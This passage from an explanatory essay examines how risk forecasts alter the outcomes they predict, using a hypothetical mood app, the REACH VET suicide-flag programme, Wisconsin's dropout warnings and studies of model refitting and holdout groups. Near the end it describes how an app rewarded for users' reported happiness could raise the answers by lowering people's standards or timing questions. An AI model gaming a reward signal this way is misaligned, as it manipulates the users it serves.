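If the app publishes 60%, everyone gets a session and 30 people have a low week. If the developer then corrects the figure to 30%, nobody gets a session and 60 people have a low week. Any figure of 50% or more leads to 30 low weeks and any lower figure leads to 60, so no figure the app publishes will match the outcome.

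Randomising brings the forecasts closer to calibration, as one would expect from Perdomo's theorem on calibrated forecasts. The app publishes 50% for a third of the people, chosen at random, and 49% for the rest. About 33 people get a session, and 10 of them have a low week. The other 67 get no session, and 40 of them have a low week. In total, 50 of the 100 people have a low week, and the published risks average 49.3%. A calibration test that rounds forecasts to the nearest ten points would show almost no error.

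| Published risk | People helped | Low weeks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 50% for everyone | 100 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 50% for a third, 49% for the rest | 33 | 50 | 0.25 |

The forecasts that pass the test leave 20 more people with a low week than the "wrong" warning of 60% does. Squared error is no better as a guide. The random mixture scores better on it than the 60% warning, and almost the same as publishing 50% for everyone, even though publishing 50% prevents 20 more low weeks than the mixture does.

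### What calibration certifies

If forecasts are calibrated, about the stated share of people who got similar figures had a low week. That is useful to a manager who wants to know how many low weeks to expect, but the figure can still be wrong for smaller groups. In the mixture, 30% of the people given a figure of 50% had a low week, compared with 60% of those given 49%. A test that separated the two figures would probably reveal this within a few hundred cases. But, as in Perdomo's example of 50% and 50.1%, it wouldn't show that another figure would have led to fewer low weeks.

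A failed calibration test is just as hard to interpret. If low weeks follow only 30% of the warnings that gave a 60% risk, the clinic's records can't show whether the sessions halved a 60% risk or the risk was 30% all along and the sessions did nothing.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The trial used a model that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimated risk was 2% or more, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up or only a small notice in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of encounters with the pop-up and 4% of those with the notice.

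The predicted risks averaged about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but the records showed none. Clinicians' responses to the warnings can't explain the whole difference, because about ten of these attempts were expected in the group with the notice, where clinicians hardly ever acted. Either the model greatly overstated the risk in these clinics or the records missed some attempts. The trial can't show whether alerts prevent attempts, because every patient had one kind of alert or the other.

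### Judging a warning by what it prevents

A developer can test whether a warning works by withholding some warnings at random. Suppose the app computes a 60% risk of a low week for each of 100 people but hides it from the clinic for a holdout group of 50. If 30 people in the holdout group have a low week, compared with 15 of the other 50, then the forecast was right about what would happen without a warning, and the warning halved the risk. If 15 people in each group have a low week, the forecast was too high and the sessions didn't reduce the risk.

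A study with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large. If the sessions only cut the risk from 60% to 55%, the study would need about 1,500 people in each group for the same chance.

Fifteen people in the holdout have a low week that a warning would have prevented. That is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the sessions work. Delaying the warnings instead of withholding them for good could reduce this harm. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of suicide-risk flags in the mental health clinics of three American health systems. The clinics start using the flags in a random order, in waves three to six months apart, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. The health systems required that every clinic eventually get the flags. The main outcome is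 the number of suicide attempts per 1,000 visits, not the accuracy of the flags.

The comparison with the holdout also gives the number of low weeks prevented per warning, which is 0.3 in the example, or one for every 3.3 warnings. This number depends on the quality of both the forecast and the help. It can also show when warnings stop being worthwhile. Suppose the clinic lowers its cutoff and warns another 100 people, whose risk of a low week is 10% without a session and 5% with one. These warnings prevent only five low weeks, so preventing each one takes 20 sessions instead of 3.3.

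An ordinary accuracy check overcounts false alarms when the session prevents low weeks. After the 60% warnings, 70 of the 100 people don't have a low week, so the check would record 70 false alarms. But 30 of them stayed well because of the session. Only 40 would have been fine anyway, and nobody can tell which 40. These counts assume that the session made nobody worse. If it prevented 35 low weeks and caused five, the net reduction would still be 30, because the holdout measures only the net effect.

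A person may be upset by a warning and still report an ordinary week, so a trial should measure harm directly. It could ask people whether the warning worried them, and count the hours spent on those who turned out not to need help. The risks are greater with suicide flags, and Stumbo and colleagues report that patients and clinicians worry about coercive or inappropriate treatment.

### Suicide-risk flags for American veterans

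The simplest evaluation compares people before and after a warning, but warnings tend to come when people are at their worst. Suppose 80 of the 100 people had a low week just before the app warned the clinic, and 30 had one after the sessions. An evaluator comparing these numbers would conclude that the warning prevented 50 low weeks, although 20 of those people would have recovered without it.

The same thing happened on a large scale with REACH VET, a programme the US Veterans Health Administration has run since 2017. Suicide attempts are very different from a low week, but the programme shows what flagging people at risk can achieve. Every month, REACH VET estimates patients' suicide risk from their health records and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and gets in touch. *Retraining the veterans health administration's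 REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports about 6,800 flags a month in 2021.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) studied 173,313 people. They compared the six months before each patient entered the top tier with the six months after. The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points. But when they ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the share fell by 7 points among the patients it would have flagged. The algorithm counts previous attempts and recent use of health care, so patients often enter the top tier during a crisis and then improve.

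To control for this effect and any general change between the two periods, McCarthy and colleagues also followed patients whose risk was just below the threshold for a flag.

| Change in share with a recorded attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme running (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

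The two differences are 2 points apart, which is the estimated effect of the programme. Adjusting for age and sex raises the estimate to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Surprisingly, this simple adjustment more than doubles the estimate, so the smaller figure is safer to rely on. The 2-point estimate amounts to one fewer patient with a recorded attempt for every 50 flags.

That is the effect of being flagged, whether or not staff reached the patient. They reached 32% of flagged patients at the start of the programme and 61% by the end of 2018, so the effect on those they reached may be larger. Clinicians who watch a patient more closely may also record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit. But the programme didn't assign flags at random, and the groups may have differed in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

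The programme has so far shown no sign of reducing deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the comparison to patients flagged up to June 2021. They estimated the ratio of the suicide rate with the programme to the rate expected without it, so a ratio below 1 would mean fewer suicides.

| Time since flag | Ratio of suicide rates | 95% confidence interval |
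|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

These intervals are compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and substantial harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients.

Suicide is so rare that almost every warning from a prediction model looks like a false alarm. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, only 0.05% of the model's positive predictions were correct, or one in 2,000, and the model missed 98.1% of deaths. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, 0.25% of top-tier patients died by suicide within six months when the programme did not yet exist, and 0.28% did while it was running. Deaths were just as rare when nobody was acting on the warnings, which suggests that successful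 prevention doesn't explain the 0.05% figure.

### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Another test comes from schools, where the outcome is graduation instead of happiness. Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave middle-school students a predicted chance of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) call a successful high-risk label a "self-negating" prophecy, because it should bring help that keeps the student in school.

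They estimated its effect with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a cutoff. A student got the high-risk label if her score plus a margin of about 3 points came to less than 78.5%. A student with a total of 78.4% is much like one with 78.6%, so if graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. This avoids the before-and-after problem because both students are on the same path until one gets the label.

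Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low one (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it equals the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimates also don't cover students far below the cutoff, who may have needed help most.

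A weak effect could mean that the schools didn't give students much effective help. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out, the state never prescribed how schools should respond to the scores, and it didn't systematically record what they did. Randomised trials of similar systems have also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues report that one trial, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found slightly less chronic absenteeism after a year but no effect on the other outcomes, which included suspensions and low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system in the same trial also reduced course failure.

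Wisconsin's scores consistently overstated the risk of dropping out. Successful warnings would produce errors in that direction, but these errors were far too large to be explained that way. Among White students given about a 35% chance of graduating, 80% graduated. Most of that 45-point gap was ordinary error, unless the help worked far better for these students than for those near the cutoff.

Perdomo and colleagues consider this error mostly harmless because the scores still ranked students well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But the error was smaller for non-White students. Non-White students who graduated at a rate of 80% had scores of about 60%, while White students with the same graduation rate had lower scores. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped these White students before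 non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. Calibration within groups therefore matters even when a service uses forecasts only to decide whom to help first.

The label may also do harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, who objected that with a list of "high risk" children "you're already labeling them". Her objection is an opinion about the system and doesn't measure harm. But if the label raised on-time graduation by 5 points across the high-risk group, nearly two-thirds of that group would have graduated on time without it, so any harm would fall on many students who didn't need the help.

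Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether schools needed individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that choosing students by school and district alone would improve graduation at least as much, and cost less. The same comparison should be made for a wellbeing app. If a university clinic could prevent as many low weeks by offering everyone a session before exams, the app's warnings would add nothing, even if they were accurate.

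### May a forecaster overstate the risk?

The 60% warning in the example is honest, because 60% is the risk without help. A developer might instead publish a figure that is too high with or without help. Suppose another 100 users have a 40% risk without a session and a 20% risk with one. An honest forecast of 40% is below the clinic's cutoff, so they get no sessions and 40 of them have a low week. If the app publishes 50%, they get sessions and 20 of them have a low week.

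Supporters of the second view have a reason to approve of the false figure, since it prevents 20 low weeks. Missing a needed session is also a more serious mistake than holding an unnecessary one, because it may mean a bad week or worse rather than a wasted hour.

If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the clinic has a good reason to act at a lower risk, but it doesn't need to give a false number. It could lower its cutoff to 40%, and the same 20 people would avoid a low week without the clinic misleading anyone. If it chose 50% because it has only 100 sessions to offer, exaggerating the risk does harm because 200 people then qualify. Dividing the sessions equally between the two groups would prevent 25 low weeks, while giving them all to the people at 60% would have prevented 30.

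Many services set their cutoff by capacity. REACH VET flags the top 0.1% whatever the scores are, and Wisconsin chose its cutoff to balance the number of students in each category. If such a service raised all its scores by the same proportion and then reset the cutoff, it would flag the same people as before.

Exaggerated warnings also erode trust, though even honest ones can do that. A clinic that sees 30 low weeks after a 60% warning may conclude that the app doubles every risk, and start halving its figures. It reads the next 60% as 30% and offers no sessions, and 60 people have a low week. The app now looks right, so the clinic trusts it again, and the cycle restarts. If the developer publishes 100% to offset the halving, the clinic reads 50% and offers sessions. But after 30 low weeks it will take 100% to mean 30%, and the developer can't publish anything higher. This assumes the clinic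 judges the app only by its latest results, and real clinicians may be more patient. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a related argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because decision-makers who don't share those preferences may ignore the predictions.

A better answer is the third view's menu, which here would give the risk as 60% without a session and 30% with one. When everyone gets a session and 30 people have a low week, the result matches the 30% forecast, so the clinic has no reason to lose trust in it. The clinic can also see that a session cuts the risk by 30 percentage points in one group and 20 in the other, and decide where to set the cutoff. The menu still needs a holdout group to keep the no-session figure up to date, and it is less reliable if users also see the figures.

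A warning can state a small risk honestly and still prompt people to act. In the Vanderbilt trial, the pop-up and the notice used the same model and the same 2% threshold, but the pop-up led to about ten times as many decisions to assess the patient. By the end of 2018, clinicians in REACH VET were reviewing the care of 88% of flagged patients, although fewer than 1% of those patients would die by suicide in the next six months. Clinicians acted on these small risks because the pop-up was hard to miss and because REACH VET gave staff a set procedure to follow. Even so, clinicians didn't choose to assess the patient after 58% of the pop-ups. An app that interrupted its users for every slight risk might lose their attention, just as one that exaggerated the risk might.

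## Can a predictor learn from outcomes its own interventions changed?

A warning that works also changes the records the developer will use to fit the next version of her app. She can't keep the first version forever. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations age, treatments improve and clinics change how they measure things. She will eventually need recent data, which will come from people the app has been helping.

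### A flag that switches itself off

Suppose half of an app's users are lonely. Without help, 60% of lonely users and 30% of the others have a low week. The developer fits her first model to data gathered before the app helped anyone, and it correctly forecasts both rates. The app then flags everyone with a forecast of 50% or more to a counsellor, whose call cuts a lonely user's risk to 30%.

After a month she refits the model on that month's records. Lonely users and the others now have low weeks equally often, so the new model gives loneliness no weight and flags nobody. The calls stop, the risk for lonely users returns to 60%, and the next refit restores the flag.

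| Month | Forecast for lonely users | Do counsellors call them? | Share who have a low week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | none | no | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | yes | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | no | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | yes | 30% |

Each model fits its own data perfectly. But the developer can't measure the effect of loneliness from the month 1 records, because every lonely user in them got a call and no other user did. Measuring it would require comparing lonely users without a call (60%) with other users without a call (30%).

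She would also draw the wrong conclusion from her accuracy score. The first model's area under the curve is 0.65 on data from before launch and 0.5, no better than guessing, on data from month 1. She would probably conclude that the model was out of date and needed a refit.

The developer would sometimes be right to drop the flag. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by using the model. If a new social club had made loneliness harmless, the ratings in month 1 would look exactly the same, and dropping the flag would be correct.

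Keeping the older records doesn't help by itself. If she refits on all the months so far without recording who got a call, the forecast for lonely users stays around 50%, and they get calls in only one month out of three.

### What repeated refitting does

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes this problem in hospitals. A prognostic model is meant to change what clinicians do. If it succeeds, outcomes and the data describing them change too.

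Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a developer repeatedly refits a model after its predictions have led to interventions. In one of their examples, a score for emergency hospital admissions shows that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them end up in hospital. A score refitted to data on the patients who were originally taking it then underestimates the drug's danger.

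In their main model, each refit uses only the latest round of records, each round involves new people, and a higher forecast leads to more help. Let h(ρ) be the risk that results when staff act on a forecast of ρ. The next forecast is then

ρ_{next} = h(ρ)

Because more help means less risk, h falls as ρ rises, so exactly one forecast matches the risk it leads to. Refitting settles on that forecast if h falls slowly enough, as in the running example with a negative slope. Liley and colleagues prove that if raising the forecast by one point near the match lowers the risk by a point or more, the forecasts normally end up alternating between two values. The theorem assumes that the risk changes smoothly with the forecast. The 50% cutoff in the loneliness example breaks that assumption, but the forecasts there also alternate.

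Suppose instead that counsellors spend time on lonely users in proportion to the forecast, so that each extra ten points cut the risk by five:

h(ρ) = 60% − 0.5ρ

The successive forecasts are 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and they eventually settle at 40%. The developer now has a stable and accurate model. But counsellors spend a third less time with lonely users than they did under the first forecast of 60%, and 10 more of every 100 lonely users have a low week. Liley and colleagues show that the settled forecast does not, in general, prevent the most bad outcomes for a given budget.

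They also prove by counterexample that a better way of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance once staff act on the forecasts. A hospital comparing the two versions might then reject the better one.

### Simulations with hospital records

A team led by Akhil Vaid at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai estimated the damage. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, they used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions and the results enter the medical records.

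HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes a model that predicts deaths and was set to catch 90% of them. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, had fallen by between 9% and 39%. Very ill patients had survived because doctors acted on the predictions, so being very ill looked less dangerous in the new data.

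One model can also spoil the data for another. The specificity of a model that predicts deaths fell by 8% to 15% when it was built after a model that predicts kidney injury was already in use. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A person who uses a mood app may also use a sleep app, and the mood app's developer would have no record of what the sleep app told that person.

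*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation that kept a published model of patients' health records fixed and changed only the outcomes. Among untreated patients whom the model would have flagged, the simulation marked a share as treated and deleted a share of that group's bad outcomes, as if the treatment had prevented them. As both shares approached 100%, the model's measured accuracy fell substantially, although the model was as good as before.

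A rule to update whenever accuracy falls would therefore trigger the cycle in the loneliness example. For this reason, Liley and colleagues called a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration proposal to allow updates to medical models under performance monitoring "potentially seriously flawed".

### The same problem in a mood app

These studies concern hospital patients, and all the numbers come from simulations. How well the results apply to wellbeing depends mainly on how well the help works. If a share s of lonely users gets help that lowers their risk by d points, refitting the model on their outcomes makes it understate lonely users' risk without help by s × d points. If d is 30, helping just over a third of lonely users is enough to lower the refitted forecast below 50% and end the calls.

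Real programmes seem to have weaker effects. REACH VET's estimated effect on recorded suicide attempts was about 2 percentage points, so a model refitted to records made during the programme would understate the risk of flagged patients by about that much.

The problem is less obvious in apps that estimate what improves a user's mood, as EmotiCal did. Suppose a bike ride lifts a user's mood by one point, and she rides only on days when the app forecasts a 4. Her mood is then 5 on days with a ride and 6 on the others. An app that refitted its estimates to those days would estimate that cycling lowers her mood by a point, and would stop suggesting it.

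### Recording what the app did

The obvious remedy is to record every forecast and action, and to include them when refitting the model. Vaid recommended that health systems track the people whom predictions have affected. For the counselling app, the log would have to include the forecast, whether a counsellor called and whether the user answered.

The developer could then fit

risk = a + b × lonely + c × call

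where "lonely" and "call" are 1 or 0, b is the effect of loneliness and c is the effect of a call. In month 1, though, every lonely user got a call and nobody else did, so the two variables are identical. The data fix a at 30% and b + c at zero, and say nothing about b or c separately.

| Effect of loneliness (b) | Effect of a call (c) | Risk for lonely users with a call | Risk for lonely users without a call |
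|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | −30 | 30% | 60% |
| +10 | −10 | 30% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| −20 | +20 | 30% | 10% |

All four rows fit the records equally well, including the last, in which loneliness protects people and calls harm them. Records from a million more users treated by the same rule wouldn't rule out any of the four.

The model can estimate the effect of calls only if some lonely users go without one, and the reason they go without affects the estimate. Suppose half of lonely users would have an 80% risk without a call and half a 40% risk, and a call halves the risk for both groups. A counsellor who is short of time calls only the high-risk half, because they sounded worst on a previous call. Their risk falls to 40%, the same as that of the users he doesn't call. The model would wrongly estimate that calls do nothing and that lonely users face a 40% risk without one.

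Lenert and colleagues proposed modelling the outcome and the interventions together. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019) that this isn't enough, and that a model used to guide treatment should predict the risk without treatment, as in the third view. They added that ordinary regression fails when treatment and risk factors influence each other over time.

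In the app, a call this week may make a user less lonely next week, and her loneliness then determines whether she gets another call. If the developer adjusts for next week's loneliness, the estimate leaves out part of the first call's benefit. Without that adjustment, it confuses the second call's effect with the reason for making it. Statisticians have methods for this, but the methods require frequent measurements and a record of everything that influenced the decision to call.

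Liley and colleagues suggest another way to use the contaminated refit, in a part of their paper that was not peer-reviewed. The developer keeps the first model running and adds the second to it. The first model gives lonely users a 60% risk, so they get a call. The second puts their remaining risk after the call at 30%, and the app uses that figure only to decide whether they need more help. This breaks the cycle without any new data. But the help accumulates with each version, so its cost has no limit, and in some simulated cases the forecasts became chaotic.

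### Holdout groups and how large they should be

A more dependable remedy is to withhold interventions from a randomly chosen group of users. The last section used a holdout group like this to judge whether a warning worked, but the group can also supply training data that the app has not influenced. The developer fits the risk model to the held-out users only and applies it to everyone.

The number of users she needs to hold out depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the app has 10,000 lonely users. She withholds calls from some of them for a week, and if fewer than half of those have a low week, she stops calls to all lonely users the following week. Their true risk of a low week without calls is 60%, so stopping would be a mistake. Holding out a user adds 0.3 low weeks on average, and a mistaken refit adds 0.3 for each of the 10,000.

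| Lonely users held out | Chance of a mistaken refit | Extra low weeks in the holdout | Expected extra low weeks from a mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.4% | 8 | 461 | 469 |
| 50 | 5.7% | 15 | 172 | 187 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 150 | 0.5% | 45 | 16 | 61 |
| 300 | 0.02% | 90 | 1 | 91 |

The best holdout here is about 150 people, or 1.5% of the lonely users. With only 1,000 lonely users, it is about 60, or 6%, so a big app needs to hold out a much smaller share of its users than a small one. If the refitted model stays in use for months instead of a week, a mistake does more harm and a larger holdout is worthwhile.

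Real models use many characteristics, and the holdout needs enough people with each. If one user in fifty has recently lost a partner, an ordinary random holdout would need 5,000 people to include 100 of them. The developer can use a smaller holdout by including a larger share of the rare groups, as long as she records the shares.

A holdout also fails if the people in it are still benefiting from earlier calls, so the developer should either keep the same people in the holdout for a while or leave a gap before counting their ratings. Held-out users may also find help elsewhere, or stop answering the app because it does nothing for them.

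### Randomising prompts

For small, frequent actions, such as a message suggesting a walk, the developer can randomise occasions instead of people. In a micro-randomised trial, the app decides at random each time whether to send the message. The developer then compares the same user's mood after occasions with and without the message.

This produces data quickly. If ratings scatter by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, as in the phone-app data described earlier, about 2,270 occasions give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 points. At five occasions a day, 33 users would provide that many in two weeks. If the app sends a prompt on only one occasion in five, to avoid annoying people, it needs about 3,540 occasions. Both figures assume occasions are independent.

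The trial can also show when prompts work, for example whether they help more on evenings when a user is alone. But it measures effects over hours, so it would miss a benefit that builds up over weeks. A benefit that lasts from one occasion to the next would be harder to detect, because a user's mood after an occasion without a prompt may still reflect the previous prompt. The results also depend on how often the app sent prompts, since a message that cheers people up when sent twice a day may irritate them when sent five times a day. To measure the effect on an outcome such as a low week, the developer would have to randomise whole weeks.

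### Reweighting old records

Developers often have years of records from earlier versions of an app, each with its own rule for who got help. They can still use these records if every kind of user had some chance of not getting help.

Suppose the app has 1,000 lonely users and 1,000 others, and counsellors call 900 of the lonely users, chosen at random. Among the 1,100 people who got no call, 60 of the 100 lonely users and 300 of the 1,000 others have a low week. That is 33%, well below the 45% there would be if nobody got a call, because few of the people who weren't called are lonely.

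To correct this, the developer divides each person's weight by the probability of the treatment they received, call or no call. A lonely user had a 10% chance of getting no call, so each uncalled lonely user counts as ten people. Their 60 low weeks become 600, and the total is 900 out of 2,000, or 45%.

She can use the same method to estimate the results of a plan nobody has tried, such as calling only lonely users who also sleep badly. She keeps the records in which counsellors happened to do what the plan would have required, and weights each record according to the chance that they would do so.

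The weighted estimate is noisier because it relies on fewer users. With 100 uncalled lonely users, the estimate of their risk has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If counsellors had called 99% of lonely users, only ten would be left, each counting as a hundred people, and the standard error would be 15 points. If they had called all of them, there would be no records of uncalled lonely users to weight.

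The weights also have to be right, which requires knowing each user's chance of getting help. The developer knows these chances exactly if the app assigns help by lottery. If a counsellor decides, she has to estimate them from the log, which won't show, for example, that he picked the users who sounded worst. The easiest way for her to improve future refits is to add a little randomness to today's rule and record the probabilities.

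### Is it fair to leave people without help?

Liley and colleagues acknowledge that people in a holdout lose whatever benefit the forecasts bring. In the example, the developer has good reason to think a call would halve a lonely user's risk, but she withholds it so that her model will work better for others, and users may reasonably object to that.

Refitting without a holdout may do more harm than using one. A holdout of 150 users leads to about 45 extra low weeks, whereas refitting without one takes calls away from all 10,000 lonely users and leads to 3,000 extra low weeks in a single week. But this argument works only if the developer has to refit. If the old model is still good, she can keep it and hold nobody out. Good totals also don't settle what she owes to a particular user, so she should ask for consent when people join and exclude anyone who may be in danger from the holdout.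 The model will then have no data on the excluded users that is unaffected by its interventions.

A staggered rollout, as in Stumbo and colleagues' trial of suicide-risk flags, eventually gives everyone help. Because more people have help in the later months, the comparison with those still waiting has to adjust for the season. This comparison is also available only once, because nobody is still waiting when the model needs a refit two years later. The developer can stagger the new version, but the people waiting for it will still have the old one, so she can learn which version is better but not what would happen without either.

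She could instead randomise only near the decision threshold, for instance among users with forecasts between 45% and 55%. If the service chose its cutoff sensibly, a call to one of these users is only just worth a counsellor's time, and that time would do about as much good elsewhere. But she would learn only about people near the cutoff. In the loneliness example, every forecast is 60% or 30%, so nobody would be randomised and she would still lack the comparison.

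If users are randomised between two forms of help, everyone gets some help. Half the lonely users might get a call and half a written exercise, after which 30% and 40% respectively have a low week. The developer learns that calls are better by ten percentage points. She doesn't learn whether the risk without help is 45% or 60%, so she can't tell how much loneliness affects that risk. The Vanderbilt trial of suicide alerts had the same limitation. If the service is committed to helping lonely users, the comparison between the two forms may be all it needs.

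The objection is weakest where help is scarce. If counsellors can make only 80 calls a week for 100 lonely users, 20 will go without whatever the developer does. Choosing the 20 by lot doesn't reduce the number of calls, and it gives her a group each week that received none. A lottery would do less good if counsellors could tell who would benefit most, but they could still call the most urgent cases first and draw lots for the remaining calls.

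### Learning from data the model has already shifted

Sometimes a developer has no group unaffected by her forecasts and can't create one. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) examines how much she can still conclude about people in general from a sample that has reacted to those forecasts, such as the users in a pilot.

The model's error outside the sample has an upper limit, part of which shrinks as the number of users, n, grows. Another part depends on m/n, where m is the largest number of users whose data change in any one round of forecasts. If the app always affects 10% of its users, this second part stays the same size however many users there are, so the limit goes to zero only if the affected share does too.

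Repeated refitting can make this worse. The paper combines two quantities into one number, q, which is larger if people's data respond strongly to the model and if the fitted model responds strongly to the data. The limit on how far the sample may have drifted after T rounds is the limit for one round multiplied by

1 + q + q² + … + q^{T−1}

After ten rounds, this factor is about 2 if q is 0.5, 10 if q is 1, and 113 if q is 1.5.

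In the worst case, the sample and the wider population react to forecasts in opposite ways. People in a pilot might trust a mood app so much that their moods follow its forecasts, while the public distrusts it and their moods move the other way. The model would then look excellent in the pilot but fail when released to the public.

The paper illustrates its limits on a refitted model's error with German employment records, because job centres use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one change in their records two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the refitted model's error in the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3 on the paper's logarithmic scale. That is a large margin, since guessing 50% for everybody gives an error of 0.69. The 3% whose records changed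 account for 0.29 of this margin, and the limited size of the sample accounts for 0.01.

The actual error could be far smaller, since the limit covers every reaction the assumptions allow. The data set also included no real forecasts, so some of the 1,816 changes would have happened anyway. And the assumptions rule out sudden jumps, such as all lonely users losing their calls at once when a forecast falls below 50%.

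In practice, it is better to forecast with the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee. The shifted samples can be used to estimate how many people will react when the app reaches everybody, and pooling several rounds makes that estimate more precise. The estimate requires a pilot group that resembles the wider population, and volunteers for a mood app may not resemble it.

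In the loneliness example, this advice means keeping the 60% from before launch as the risk without a call, and comparing it with the 30% from month 1 to estimate what a call achieves. The estimate holds as long as loneliness affects people as it did before launch. To check this, the developer would have to leave some lonely users without a call again.

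## Does acting on predicted happiness change lives, people or only their answers?

If lonely users report fewer low weeks once the calls begin, the developer can't tell why, because she knows only what they typed. A call may have led one user to join a choir, persuaded another that a week alone is nothing to complain about, and made a third reluctant to disappoint a kind counsellor. She would see the same records for all three and conclude that the calls helped.

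If the developer also rewards the app for those answers, it will do more of whatever raises them, including things she never intended.

### Three ways to raise an answer

Suppose a user's answer to a question about her life satisfaction follows this rule:

answer = 5 + circumstances − standard

In the running example, the woman's circumstances are how well her life is going and her standard is how good a life she expects, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone whose life just meets their standard answers 5. She has circumstances of 6 and a standard of 5, so she answers 6.

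The app has three units of effort to use on her. It can either improve her circumstances by one point, perhaps by finding her a choir, or lower her standard by three points, perhaps by telling her every evening how little other people have.

| Use of three units of effort | Circumstances | Standard | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Improve her circumstances | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Lower her standard | 6 | 2 | 9 |

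An app rewarded when a user says she is happy would lower her standard for happiness. Hibbard came to see the same fault in his own design for a machine, which would have made people easier to satisfy.

The result depends on assumptions about how much effort each change takes. If each unit of effort improved her circumstances by a point, both uses would lead to a 9. Sending messages takes almost no time or money, while better housing or new friends take both, so standards might well be easier for an app to change. But people may resist changing their standards, and nobody has measured how much effort it takes to shift them.

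The app could also raise her answer without changing her life or her standard, for example by asking her just after a funny video or only on Friday evenings. The formula leaves this out because it assumes she reports exactly what she thinks.

A developer could cause any of these changes without planning to. If a message saying that most people feel this way led to higher happiness ratings than one suggesting a call to a friend, the developer would keep the first message without knowing whether it had comforted people, taught them to expect less or made them embarrassed to complain.

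### When expecting less is contentment

Lowering a standard can be good for a person. If the woman stops comparing her flat with her richer sister's, she may enjoy her evenings there more. A therapist who helps a perfectionist accept ordinary work also lowers a standard, and most people would call that help. But a woman whose partner belittles her may also come to expect nothing better, and her gain under the formula is the same.

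One difference between making peace with a small flat and giving up is that somebody who has made peace will usually accept a larger one at the same rent, while somebody who has given up may not look for one. It also matters whether the woman could see the reasons behind whatever changed her standard, as in Farina's test for manipulation.

Asking her afterwards whether she approves of the change is less helpful than it seems. If the app has lowered her standard, she will judge the change by that lower standard and probably say yes.

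### The same app, a different person each month

Standards would probably shift over months, but the distribution map, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, has no memory. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced it with a transition map, which also takes account of what people are like already:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

Here d_t is the distribution of people and outcomes in month t, and θ_t is the model in use that month. The same model can therefore produce different outcomes in January and June.

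In one of their examples, a share δ of the population reflects the current model and the rest stays as it was the month before:

d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(θ_t)

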